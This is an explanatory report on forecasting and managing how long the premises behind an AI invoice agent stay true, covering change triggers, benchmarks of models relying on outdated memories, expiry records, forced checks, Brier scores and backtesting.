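A trigger is an event that prompts a check, such as a new entry in a changelog, a deprecation notice or a failed test call. If the ledger's format changes 0.3 times a year, weekly checks would mean more than 170 checks for each change found. A reliable notice from the vendor would make almost all of them unnecessary. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same choice for caches, the temporary copies that software keeps of frequently used data. It concluded that messages sent after a change usually add less overhead than timers when copies have to be very fresh. But the source of the data has to send those messages, and a vendor may not.

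The signals that do arrive can be poor. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, examined sitemaps, files in which websites list their pages and can say when each last changed. For the pages in one large dataset, fewer than one signal in five came with a real change by Google's definition, and more than half of the changes came without a signal. They model the probability that a copy is still correct as

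exp(−αt) × wⁿ,

where α is the rate of changes that produce no signal, t the time since the last check, w the share of signals that are false, and n the number of signals since that check.

If the company checks after every signal, its scheduled checks have to catch only the changes that come without one. When signals accompany a share p of the changes, r in the interval formula becomes r(1 − p), and the interval between scheduled checks grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). In the $50 example, the interval grows from 27 to 38 days if signals accompany half of the changes, and to 85 days if they accompany 90%. Scheduled checks therefore remain necessary unless signals accompany almost all changes.

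Deprecation marks alone would lengthen the interval by at most 7%, because they preceded at most 13% of the breaking versions that Yasmin and colleagues found. False signals matter less, because each adds only one check. If half of the changes produce a signal and 80% of signals are false, a premise with a hazard of 0.5 a year produces about 1.25 signals a year, compared with more than 13 scheduled checks at 27-day intervals.

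In Bharti's scanner for MCP servers, expiry dates missed most of the outdated verdicts. The scanner judged each server's description once and gave the verdict an expiry date. Of 18,543 verdicts in use, 747 applied to a description that the publisher had replaced, but only 13 of those had expired. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the current text with that of the judged text identified all 747. About half had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry, so a shorter expiry period wouldn't have fixed those. Bharti now combines the fingerprint with periodic checks of the whole registry. Checking after each change would mean about 39 descriptions a day, compared with 2,700 a day for checking everything weekly.

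A trigger has to monitor what the agent depends on. The registry that Kraishan examined holds no tool definitions, so a company can't detect tool changes by monitoring the registry alone. Monitoring version numbers would also have missed the drift in the documentation tool that Chen and colleagues tested.

Test calls can reveal such drift, but they also produce false alarms. By day 69, the responses from ten tools in that study had changed, but the researchers' own testing setup had caused the change for three of them. The wholesale company should run its sample invoice from a stable computer and have someone look at any difference before concluding that a premise has expired.

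The agent's normal work also checks the premises it uses every day, and ERRAND relies on those checks before it takes any steps just for checking. If the bank drops the sign-in method, the next payment fails and the company knows within hours. But every call still succeeds if the sales tax rate changes or Mertens stops examining requests, so those premises need a scheduled check or a notice from outside.

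When a premise comes with a promised notice period, the notice is useful only if someone reads it in time. If Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model and the company needs 40 days to test a replacement, someone has to check the deprecation page at least every 20 days, even if the formula for T gives a longer interval. If the notice is shorter than 40 days, as Google's sometimes is, the company has to keep a tested replacement ready.

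## Recording expiry so that the agent acts on it

Even if the personnel office reports on the right day that Ruth Keller has left her post, the invoice agent may still send her the next large invoice. Models do somewhat worse after a tool's description changes, even when given the new description, so a correct premise record does not guarantee correct behaviour.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when something they learned about a user is no longer true. In one scenario, the user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg, without mentioning cycling. The 400 scenarios are set in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and each has three queries. For the cycling scenario, the first query asks whether the user still cycles to work. The second presupposes that they do and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third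 asks for a commuting plan for the week, which should no longer involve cycling.

The table averages the scores over two kinds of scenario, described further below.

| Model | Detects the outdated belief | Rejects a question that presupposes it | Changes its behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 2% | 33% | 22.4% |
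| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 1% | 15% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15% | 1% | 14% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68.0% |

Every plain model did worst on questions that presupposed the outdated belief. That is a problem for the invoice agent because people often phrase instructions this way. For example, "Get Keller's approval for this one, as usual" presupposes premise 8. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

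The last two rows add software that manages the model's memory. LightMem often found the new information, but even then it failed 99% of the time on questions that presupposed the old belief. It had rarely marked the old entry as needing an update. When new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, immediately checks which old entries still hold. This helped a great deal, but the model still changed its behaviour in only 38% of cases, and the same team designed the benchmark. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap in Claude Sonnet 5 and other models, which often described a conflict between two memories without asking the question that would have changed their recommendation.

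STALE sets a harder task than a deployment needs to, because nobody in its conversations ever says that the old belief is false. The company can state in the premise record that a belief is no longer true.

### Stating when a premise stops applying

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 pieces of official guidance on medicine, law, software and platform policies that had once been correct. On medical questions that each model answered correctly without help, one outdated document made 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 30% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. A standing instruction to follow the staff handbook could therefore do harm once the handbook is out of date.

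For 50 of the cases, official sources showed exactly when the old guidance ended. Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the same document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid the first time and outdated the second. The table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell between the two dates. For a perfect model, it would fall by 100 points.

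| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in 6 of the 50 cases that required it. It did so in all 50 when the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying. The comparison is slightly unfair because the dates-only prompt didn't contain the end date, so a model could pass only if it had learned in training when the guidance changed. But most premise records also omit the end date, and no model could have learned in training when Keller left.

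"Last confirmed: 3 November 2026" is only a date. With the 21-day re-check interval calculated for premise 8, a better record would read:

- Claim: Ruth Keller approves invoices above €10,000.
- Last confirmed: 3 November 2026.
- Use without checking until: 24 November 2026. After that, ask the personnel office before relying on this claim.

The agent also needs today's date in its instructions. The record shouldn't give 24 November as the end of Keller's authority, because that date is only a deadline for checking. If it did, the agent might tell a supplier that she has left. But if the bank announces that it will drop the sign-in method on 1 March, the record for premise 4 should give that as the end date.

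The experiment used open models that were already old, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't repeat the 50-case test on a leading model. However, they did test GPT-5.5 on 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly unaided, and it got 74 of them wrong after being shown outdated documents. So outdated text can still mislead a stronger model.

There is better evidence that explicit statements work on strong models. The six models in Nakayashiki's first experiment included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Once they saw the record withdrawing the old ban on discounts, nearly all of their decisions followed it, as did 247 of 250 decisions by ten other models. An explicit end date will therefore probably work on the strongest current models too, but it is unclear whether they still need one.

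### Old facts beside new ones

After a premise changes, the agent's memory may contain both the old and new versions. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the old version affects a model's answers. For each of 74 questions, two models received four numbered statements, including the current answer, and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the old answer took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the old answer.

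The test may exaggerate the danger for a deployment, because its "current" facts were invented and the old ones were often true. For example, the models were supposed to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. They may have preferred Beaumarchais because they already knew he wrote it, but no model has such prior knowledge about Keller.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When old versions of the facts were present and nothing was dated, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Showing the year of each statement raised this to 98.3%, and so did removing the old versions. Dates are evidently enough when the model only has to pick the newer of two statements, but they help much less when it has to judge whether a single statement still holds.

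A wrong date can do more harm than no date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, put an outdated note in the prompt beside the current value from an authoritative source. An eight-billion-parameter model ignored the plain note but always followed the version made to look most current. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed that version 63% of the time. The company should therefore date a record by when someone confirmed the fact. If software stamps an old staff list with the day it was copied, Keller's outdated entry may look newer than her successor's.

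Removing the old note beforehand gave the most reliable results, with accuracy between 95% and 100% at all four model sizes. But permanent deletion is risky. Murshed tested a method in which a model edits or deletes related entries whenever a new fact arrives. When the weaker of two models did this, the search results contained no version of the fact for 13% of the questions. The company also needs to keep the old entry, because Keller's approvals from May remain valid. It can move expired premises to an archive that the agent searches only for questions about the past. Marking them as expired isn't enough if the search ignores the marks, as Murshed found with the default search in Graphiti, a memory product.

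### When other conclusions depend on the premise

When a premise expires, conclusions drawn from it may remain. Since the 1970s, researchers have built truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when those reasons fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied the idea to agents' memories. Their software links each record to the records that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a record, the software follows these links and gives each dependent record a new status.

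Suppose the personnel office reports that Keller has left and names her successor. The agent's memory might change as follows:

| Record | Link | New status |
|---|---|---|
| Keller approves invoices above €10,000 | Contradicted by the report | Superseded |
| Large invoices receive approval within two days | Conclusion drawn from Keller's habits | Needs verification |
| Submit Harbour Packaging's invoices three days before they are due | Decision based on the two-day figure | Historical only |
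| Paul Mertens approves changes to bank details | None | Active |

The agent has to find out how quickly the successor works before it relies on the two-day figure again. The three-day rule stays on file as a record of what the company decided, but it no longer applies to new invoices. The premise about Mertens is worded much like the one about Keller, so software that looked for similar text might have marked it doubtful too.

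If it turned out that Keller had never had the authority, the links would also show which payments someone has to recheck.

In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. PACMI got 3 of the 100 questions of that type wrong with this step and 50 without it. When PACMI didn't mark dependent records, its total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old records, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and marking may matter more in a larger memory.

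The researchers also supplied the links by hand. Leaving a model to work them out is risky. In STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of outdated beliefs when the new information concerned the same matter, but only 69% when it had to infer a knock-on effect. In each premise record, the company can list the rules and settings based on that premise. If a conclusion also rests on a second, sound premise, the company should note this in the list, because PACMI's rule would mark the conclusion as doubtful despite that support.

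### Expiry date, confidence score or forced check

The company can build a shelf-life estimate into the agent in three ways. With a hard expiry date, the agent stops using the premise on a set day. With a confidence score, it trusts the premise less as time passes. With a forced check, it must confirm the premise before any action that could do serious harm. If the estimate is too long, the agent relies on outdated facts, and if it is too short, the agent repeats look-ups needlessly. *ChronoState* (2026) describes the same two errors in agents that ignore how much time has passed.

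| Design | If the estimate is too long | If the estimate is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Hard expiry date | The agent uses an expired premise until the date, without any warning | The agent stops work or asks for a check although the premise holds |
| Falling confidence score | The score stays too high, so the agent trusts an expired premise | The score drops too soon, so the agent distrusts a true premise |
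| Forced check | Large actions still get a check, but some smaller ones go ahead without one | The company pays for some unnecessary checks |

A confidence score with a fixed threshold is equivalent to a hard expiry date. With a hazard of 0.2 a year, the score exp(−0.2t) falls to 90% after about 192 days, so an agent that stops trusting the premise at 90% acts as if it had an expiry date 192 days away. If the true hazard is three times as high, 27% of such premises will have expired by that day instead of the planned 10%. If it is a third as high, only 3.5% will have expired, and the agent will stop trusting many premises that still hold.

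A freshness score is more useful for deciding what to check first than what is true. In the test by Syed and colleagues, freshness scores identified wrong answers no better than chance. In Murshed's data, a ranking that combined similarity with age put the current fact first for 78% of questions, while taking the newer of the two closest matches did so for 93%.

A hard date works best when the end is known and software enforces it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German law as it stood on particular dates. Before the model saw any text, software removed every version of a statute that was not in force on the date in question. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the right outcome in about 80% of the questions on single provisions of older law, compared with 64% using web search and 35% from memory. Part of the gain came from having the text of the statute,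 but accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter. Leaving people to act on a date is less reliable, since most of the migrations from retired models that Kim studied happened after the shutdown.

Forced checks depend least on the estimate. A check is worthwhile when the chance that the premise has expired, multiplied by the possible loss, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check with Mertens costs $5, the estimated chance that he has stopped examining changes to bank details is 2%, and the company would lose the whole payment if a fraudster had made the change. The agent should then check before any payment above $250 to a changed account. If the true chance is 6%, the threshold should have been $83, so the error affects only payments between $83 and $250, and the agent would check a $20,000 payment either way.

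The threshold should apply to the total of the payments made in reliance on the premise before the next check. Thirty payments of $100 to the same changed account are each below $250, but together they put $3,000 at risk.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checks of this kind in a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The software weighs the harm an action could do against the resources each check needs and how reliable the check is, and can also refuse to act.

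| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 24% | 1.98 | 63% |
| Check selectively, refuse if still unsafe | 0% | 1.22 | 44% |

Checking everything still let some harm through, probably because the test included unreliable checks and premises that nothing could confirm. The selective policy avoided that harm by refusing more than half of the actions. With the invoice agent, a clerk would have to handle each refused payment, so the company would need enough staff.

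A forced check can also give the wrong answer if its source is out of date. In the earlier example, Keller gave up her post on 30 June, but the staff directory wasn't updated until 12 July. An agent that checked the directory on 5 July would have confirmed a premise that was already false, then trusted it for another 21 days.

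## Testing whether the forecasts were right

Once the company has used its forecasts for a while, it should test how good they were. Counting how many came true is a poor test, because if 10% of premises expire in a year, someone who always predicts no change is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the premises.

Weather forecasters had this problem as early as 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes for 18 regions of the United States. He claimed an accuracy of more than 95%, but a critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. Finley's forecasts were right less often, 96.6% of the time, but they predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that the constant forecast would have missed.

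### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score measures how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. For each premise, p is the forecast probability that it would expire by a set date, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (p − y)² across all premises, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose the company's forecaster gives four of 20 premises a 30% chance of expiring within a year and the other sixteen a 5% chance. A year later, one of the four and one of the sixteen have expired.

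| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No change (0% for every premise) | (2 × 1²) / 20 | 0.100 |
| Class average (10% for every premise) | (2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 | 0.090 |
| The forecaster | (0.7² + 3 × 0.3² + 0.95² + 15 × 0.05²) / 20 | 0.085 |

All three sets of forecasts are 90% accurate, because none gave any premise more than an even chance of expiring. Their Brier scores differ, though the forecaster's was only 6% better than the class average's. For a fair comparison, the class average has to come from earlier years, since nobody knew this year's 10% expiry rate in advance.

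A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the premises given a 30% chance of expiring do expire, and likewise for other probabilities. Here, one in four and one in sixteen expired, which is about as close to the forecasts as such small groups allow. But forecasting the class average for every premise was perfectly calibrated too, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which premises are more likely to expire.

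Calibration can even favour the less useful forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% looks worse calibrated if one of the five wins, because 20% of the front-runners became pope instead of the predicted 10%. Yet the second forecast is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

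Brier scores aren't comparable between kinds of premise. A forecaster who knows only the true rate b at which a kind of premise expires scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for premises that expire half the time and 0.0475 for those that expire 5% of the time. Model versions would therefore affect a combined score much more than approvers would, so each kind needs its own score.

Paleka and colleagues also recommend the logarithmic score, which averages the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It severely penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who gave an expiry zero probability gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

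### Premises that have not expired yet

The simplest way to handle unfinished lifetimes is to ask about a fixed period, such as "Will this premise expire within twelve months of its confirmation?" If the premise is still true after twelve months, the answer is no, however long it lasts after that. Premises confirmed less than twelve months ago have to be left out of the test until the twelve months have passed.

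Counting a premise as soon as it expires, before its full year is up, makes the measured expiry rate too high, because premises of the same age that haven't expired can't be counted yet. Suppose the company confirmed 100 premises a year ago and another 100 six months ago, and 20% of such premises expire within a year. Of the older group, 20 have expired, 11 of them in the first six months. Of the newer group, 11 have expired so far. Adding only those 11 to the older group gives 31 expiries among 111 premises, or 28%, and a correct forecast of 20% would look too low.

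Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, recommend leaving out every premise whose observation period is shorter than the horizon, whether or not the premise has expired. Here that leaves only the older group, which gives the correct 20%. The method works when the company knows how long it could have observed each premise, which it does if answers are missing only because the record stops today.

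The more common method keeps the early expiries and gives extra weight to the cases that stayed under observation longest. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, describe it as imitating a record without censoring. Each known answer gets a weight of one divided by the chance that a premise was still under observation at that point. In the example, that chance is 1 during the first six months and 0.5 afterwards:

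- The 22 early expiries count once each, for a total of 22.
- The 9 later expiries count twice each, for 18.
- The 80 premises that lasted the year count twice each, for 160.

The expired share is then 40 out of 200, or 20% again. The company would multiply each squared error by the same weights to get a Brier score.

The usual version of this score, like the Kaplan–Meier curve, assumes that censoring is unrelated to lifetime. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the score can be biased when the two are related.

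A poorly chosen score can also rank a worse forecast above a better one. Kvamme and Borgan compared two ways of predicting when customers would leave a music streaming service. One dropped customers whose subscriptions were still running when the data ended, which made departures look too likely. The usual weighted score still ranked it ahead of the sounder method at long horizons. Leaving out everyone whose observation period was too short reversed the ranking.

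### Running a backtest

Waiting a year for results is slow. In a backtest, the company pretends that it is making the forecasts at some past date.

1. Choose a date, such as 1 November 2025, and collect the records as they stood that day.
2. List the premises that held then, including those about tools and suppliers that have since gone.
3. Forecast each premise's chance of expiring by 1 November 2026, using only the earlier records.
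4. Find out what happened, and score the forecasts against no change and the class average.
5. Repeat from other past dates.

For the second step, today's supplier list is no better than the current staff directory, because it omits suppliers that have gone. Later corrections also cause problems. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002 and that many financial databases no longer show the original figures. A staff directory corrected since November 2025 has the same fault, so the company needs the saved copy.

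Searching the web "as of" a past date can also leak later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and search engines use later data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021.

The questions in a backtest can also give away the answers. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Similarly, if the company runs a backtest after two years and asks whether premises will last five, only the expired ones have answers. The company must use only questions for which it could already have confirmed any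 of the possible answers.

Checking forecasts on several dates is better than checking them on one, because premises fail together. For example, a forecaster who always predicts that premises about approvers will soon fail will look very accurate in the year of a reorganisation.

### When a language model already knows the answer

A language model's training data is another source of leaks. If the company asks a current model to imagine that it is August 2025 and estimate the chance that Colorado's AI act will start on 1 February 2026, the model's training data probably includes the news that the legislature postponed it. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this, because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, models can't reliably date their own knowledge.

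Even a vague memory of the outcome distorts the score. If it moves the forecast halfway towards the truth, the squared error falls by 75%. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measured the effect by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. In the example with 20 premises, the forecaster beat the class average by 0.005, so one leaked document per question could improve the score by more than the forecaster's skill did.

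The usual check for leaked answers is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't establish whether answers leaked. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has more information about the world near its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern as a leak.

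Better comparisons, such as against a second model that can't have seen the answers, showed signs of a leak in GPT-5.5 around its December 2025 cutoff. They showed no significant leak in the other leading models tested, though a small one could have gone undetected.

The safest test uses events after the model's release, because the model may have learned earlier outcomes in training. The model's stated training cutoff is less reliable, since later training stages may include newer material, and Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after it. This leak affects forecasts about public premises, such as laws and model shutdowns, but not the company's internal ones. It also doesn't affect a Kaplan–Meier curve calculated from frozen records.

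### Detecting a change in the rate

A forecast can pass every backtest and still fail next year because premises have started to expire faster. Jarman and Smith (2012) point out that slow changes in the system being forecast make estimates of forecast skill unreliable. Such changes are probably the greatest threat to shelf-life forecasts, which all assume that the future will resemble some part of the record.

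The company can look for such a change by grouping premises into cohorts by the year they were confirmed and comparing the cohorts at the same age. Comparing the average lifetimes of premises that have already expired gives the wrong answer. The four cohorts below each have 100 premises and the same constant hazard of 0.3 a year.

| Confirmed on 1 December | Expired by 1 December 2026 | Average lifetime of those | Expired within their first year |
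|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | 19 months | 26 |
| 2023 | 59 | 15 months | 26 |
| 2024 | 45 | 11 months | 26 |
| 2025 | 26 | 6 months | 26 |

The underlying lifetimes haven't changed. They appear to get shorter in the third column because it counts only finished lifetimes, and a premise from the 2025 cohort can't have finished one longer than a year. Google's withdrawn models from the second half of 2026 look short-lived partly for the same reason. The last column allows a fair comparison between cohorts.

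If first-year expiries had risen from 15 in the 2022 cohort to 26 in the 2025 cohort, that would be a reasonable warning but not proof that premises were expiring faster, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 20 premises in each cohort, the same shares would be three and five, which would not be evidence of a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the first-year expiry rate from 10% to 20%, the company would need about 200 premises in each cohort.

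The comparison should stay within one kind of premise, because a company that has replaced old software libraries with MCP servers will see shorter lifetimes overall even if neither kind expires faster than before. The comparison should also count expiries per premise-year in each calendar year. A vendor that speeds up its releases in 2026 affects premises of every age at once, and the first-year figures for older cohorts can't show that.

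### How wide a forecast should be

The invented directory had 30 expiries among 120 managers, or a rate of 0.29 a year. With a steady rate, the relative error comes only from the small count and is about 1/√30, or 18%. If the rate also drifts, a simple model lets its logarithm move up or down at random by a typical amount d each year. The relative error k years ahead is then roughly

√(1/x + kd²),

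where x is the number of expiries in the record. The 95% range runs from the rate divided by exp(1.96 × error) to the rate multiplied by it. The table uses a d of 0.3, which means that the rate typically changes by about a third from one year to the next.

| Forecast for | Rate per year, if steady | Rate per year, if drifting | Chance of lasting that year, if drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.57 | 56% to 87% |
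| The year after | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.71 | 49% to 89% |
| The third year | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.85 | 43% to 91% |

Drift hardly changes the best single estimate for Keller, which stays near 75% for next year, but it widens the range of expiries the company should plan for. Among 120 managers, that range is 16 to 52, compared with 22 to 40 if the rate were steady. Chance variation next year widens both ranges a little more.

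The company can estimate d from how much its yearly rates have varied, after subtracting the variation that small counts would produce anyway. With only three or four years of data, this estimate is little better than a guess.

### Judgement when a trend speeds up

AI progress is a recent test of how people forecast when a rate may have changed. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

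Todd's explanation of his own errors is the most useful part for estimating expiry. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts were too low. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

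Suppose a company has 120 premises and its expiry rate seems to have doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. About 22 premises are likely to expire over the next year if the old rate returns, and about 40 if the new one persists. Averaging the two forecasts gives about 31, which is not the likely result in either case. It is better to plan for both and see which rate fits the expiries over the next few months.

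The evidence is limited even as a test of judgement. Most of Todd's questions depend on the overall speed of AI progress, so a dozen misses in one direction are closer to one large miss than to twelve separate ones. Forecasters also did better on a different set of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

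Todd's results don't justify shortening every shelf life. He scored predictions of capability and revenue, not of how long a fact would stay true. Faster progress could shorten the life of model versions, but it gives no reason to expect that Harbour Packaging will close sooner or that parliament will change the sales tax.

### What a small record can show

Suppose a team watches 20 premises and forecasts that 5% of them, or one, will expire in a year. A single expiry would still be quite likely if the true rate were 10%.

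| Expiries in a year | If the true rate is 5% | If the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 38% | 27% |
| Two | 19% | 29% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

Exactly one premise expiring is only 1.4 times as likely when the chance of expiry is 5% as when it is 10%, so that result barely helps to tell a good forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of two.

Judging a forecaster's skill at telling which premises are more likely to expire is harder still. Even if the forecaster who gave four premises 30% and sixteen 5% had the probabilities exactly right, the class average would still get a better Brier score by chance in about one year out of four. The company would need about 560 such premises to have an 80% chance of showing that the forecaster was better than the class average. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz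 and Hashino, 2008) likewise found that it takes a few hundred forecasts with known outcomes to establish skill at predicting infrequent events.

Asking about the same 20 premises every month would produce 240 forecasts a year, but these would be far from independent, because most of the premises and their risks stay the same from month to month. Testing many methods on one small record is also risky, because the method with the best score will probably have been lucky.

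### Pooling across teams and firms

Twenty-eight teams with 20 premises each would together have the 560. They could be departments of one company or separate firms, as long as they all use the same definition of expiry and leave out corrections. Each shared record needs only the kind of premise, the date it was last confirmed, the forecast and its date, and the outcome with its date and cause. It doesn't need Keller's name. The teams should submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known, because otherwise those with embarrassing results may withhold them.

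Pooled premises can still fail together. If 28 firms use the same bank and it withdraws one sign-in method, the record gains 28 expiries but only one event. When m premises share a vendor and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, n premises carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 560 premises, 28 to a vendor and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 62. Firms with different vendors therefore add much more to the pool than firms with the same ones.

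Pooling can also hide differences, as CAWCR warns, and make forecasters look more skilful than they are. If half of the pooled premises expire at 30% a year and half at 4%, the overall average is 17%. A forecaster who knows only each premise's kind, and forecasts the rate for that kind, will score about 12% better than one who forecasts 17% for every premise. The baseline should therefore be the rate for each kind of premise.

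A firm may also differ from the pool, for instance because it reorganises more often. The firm can use the pooled rate as the class rate in the earlier formula for adjusted rates and give its own record more weight as that record grows.
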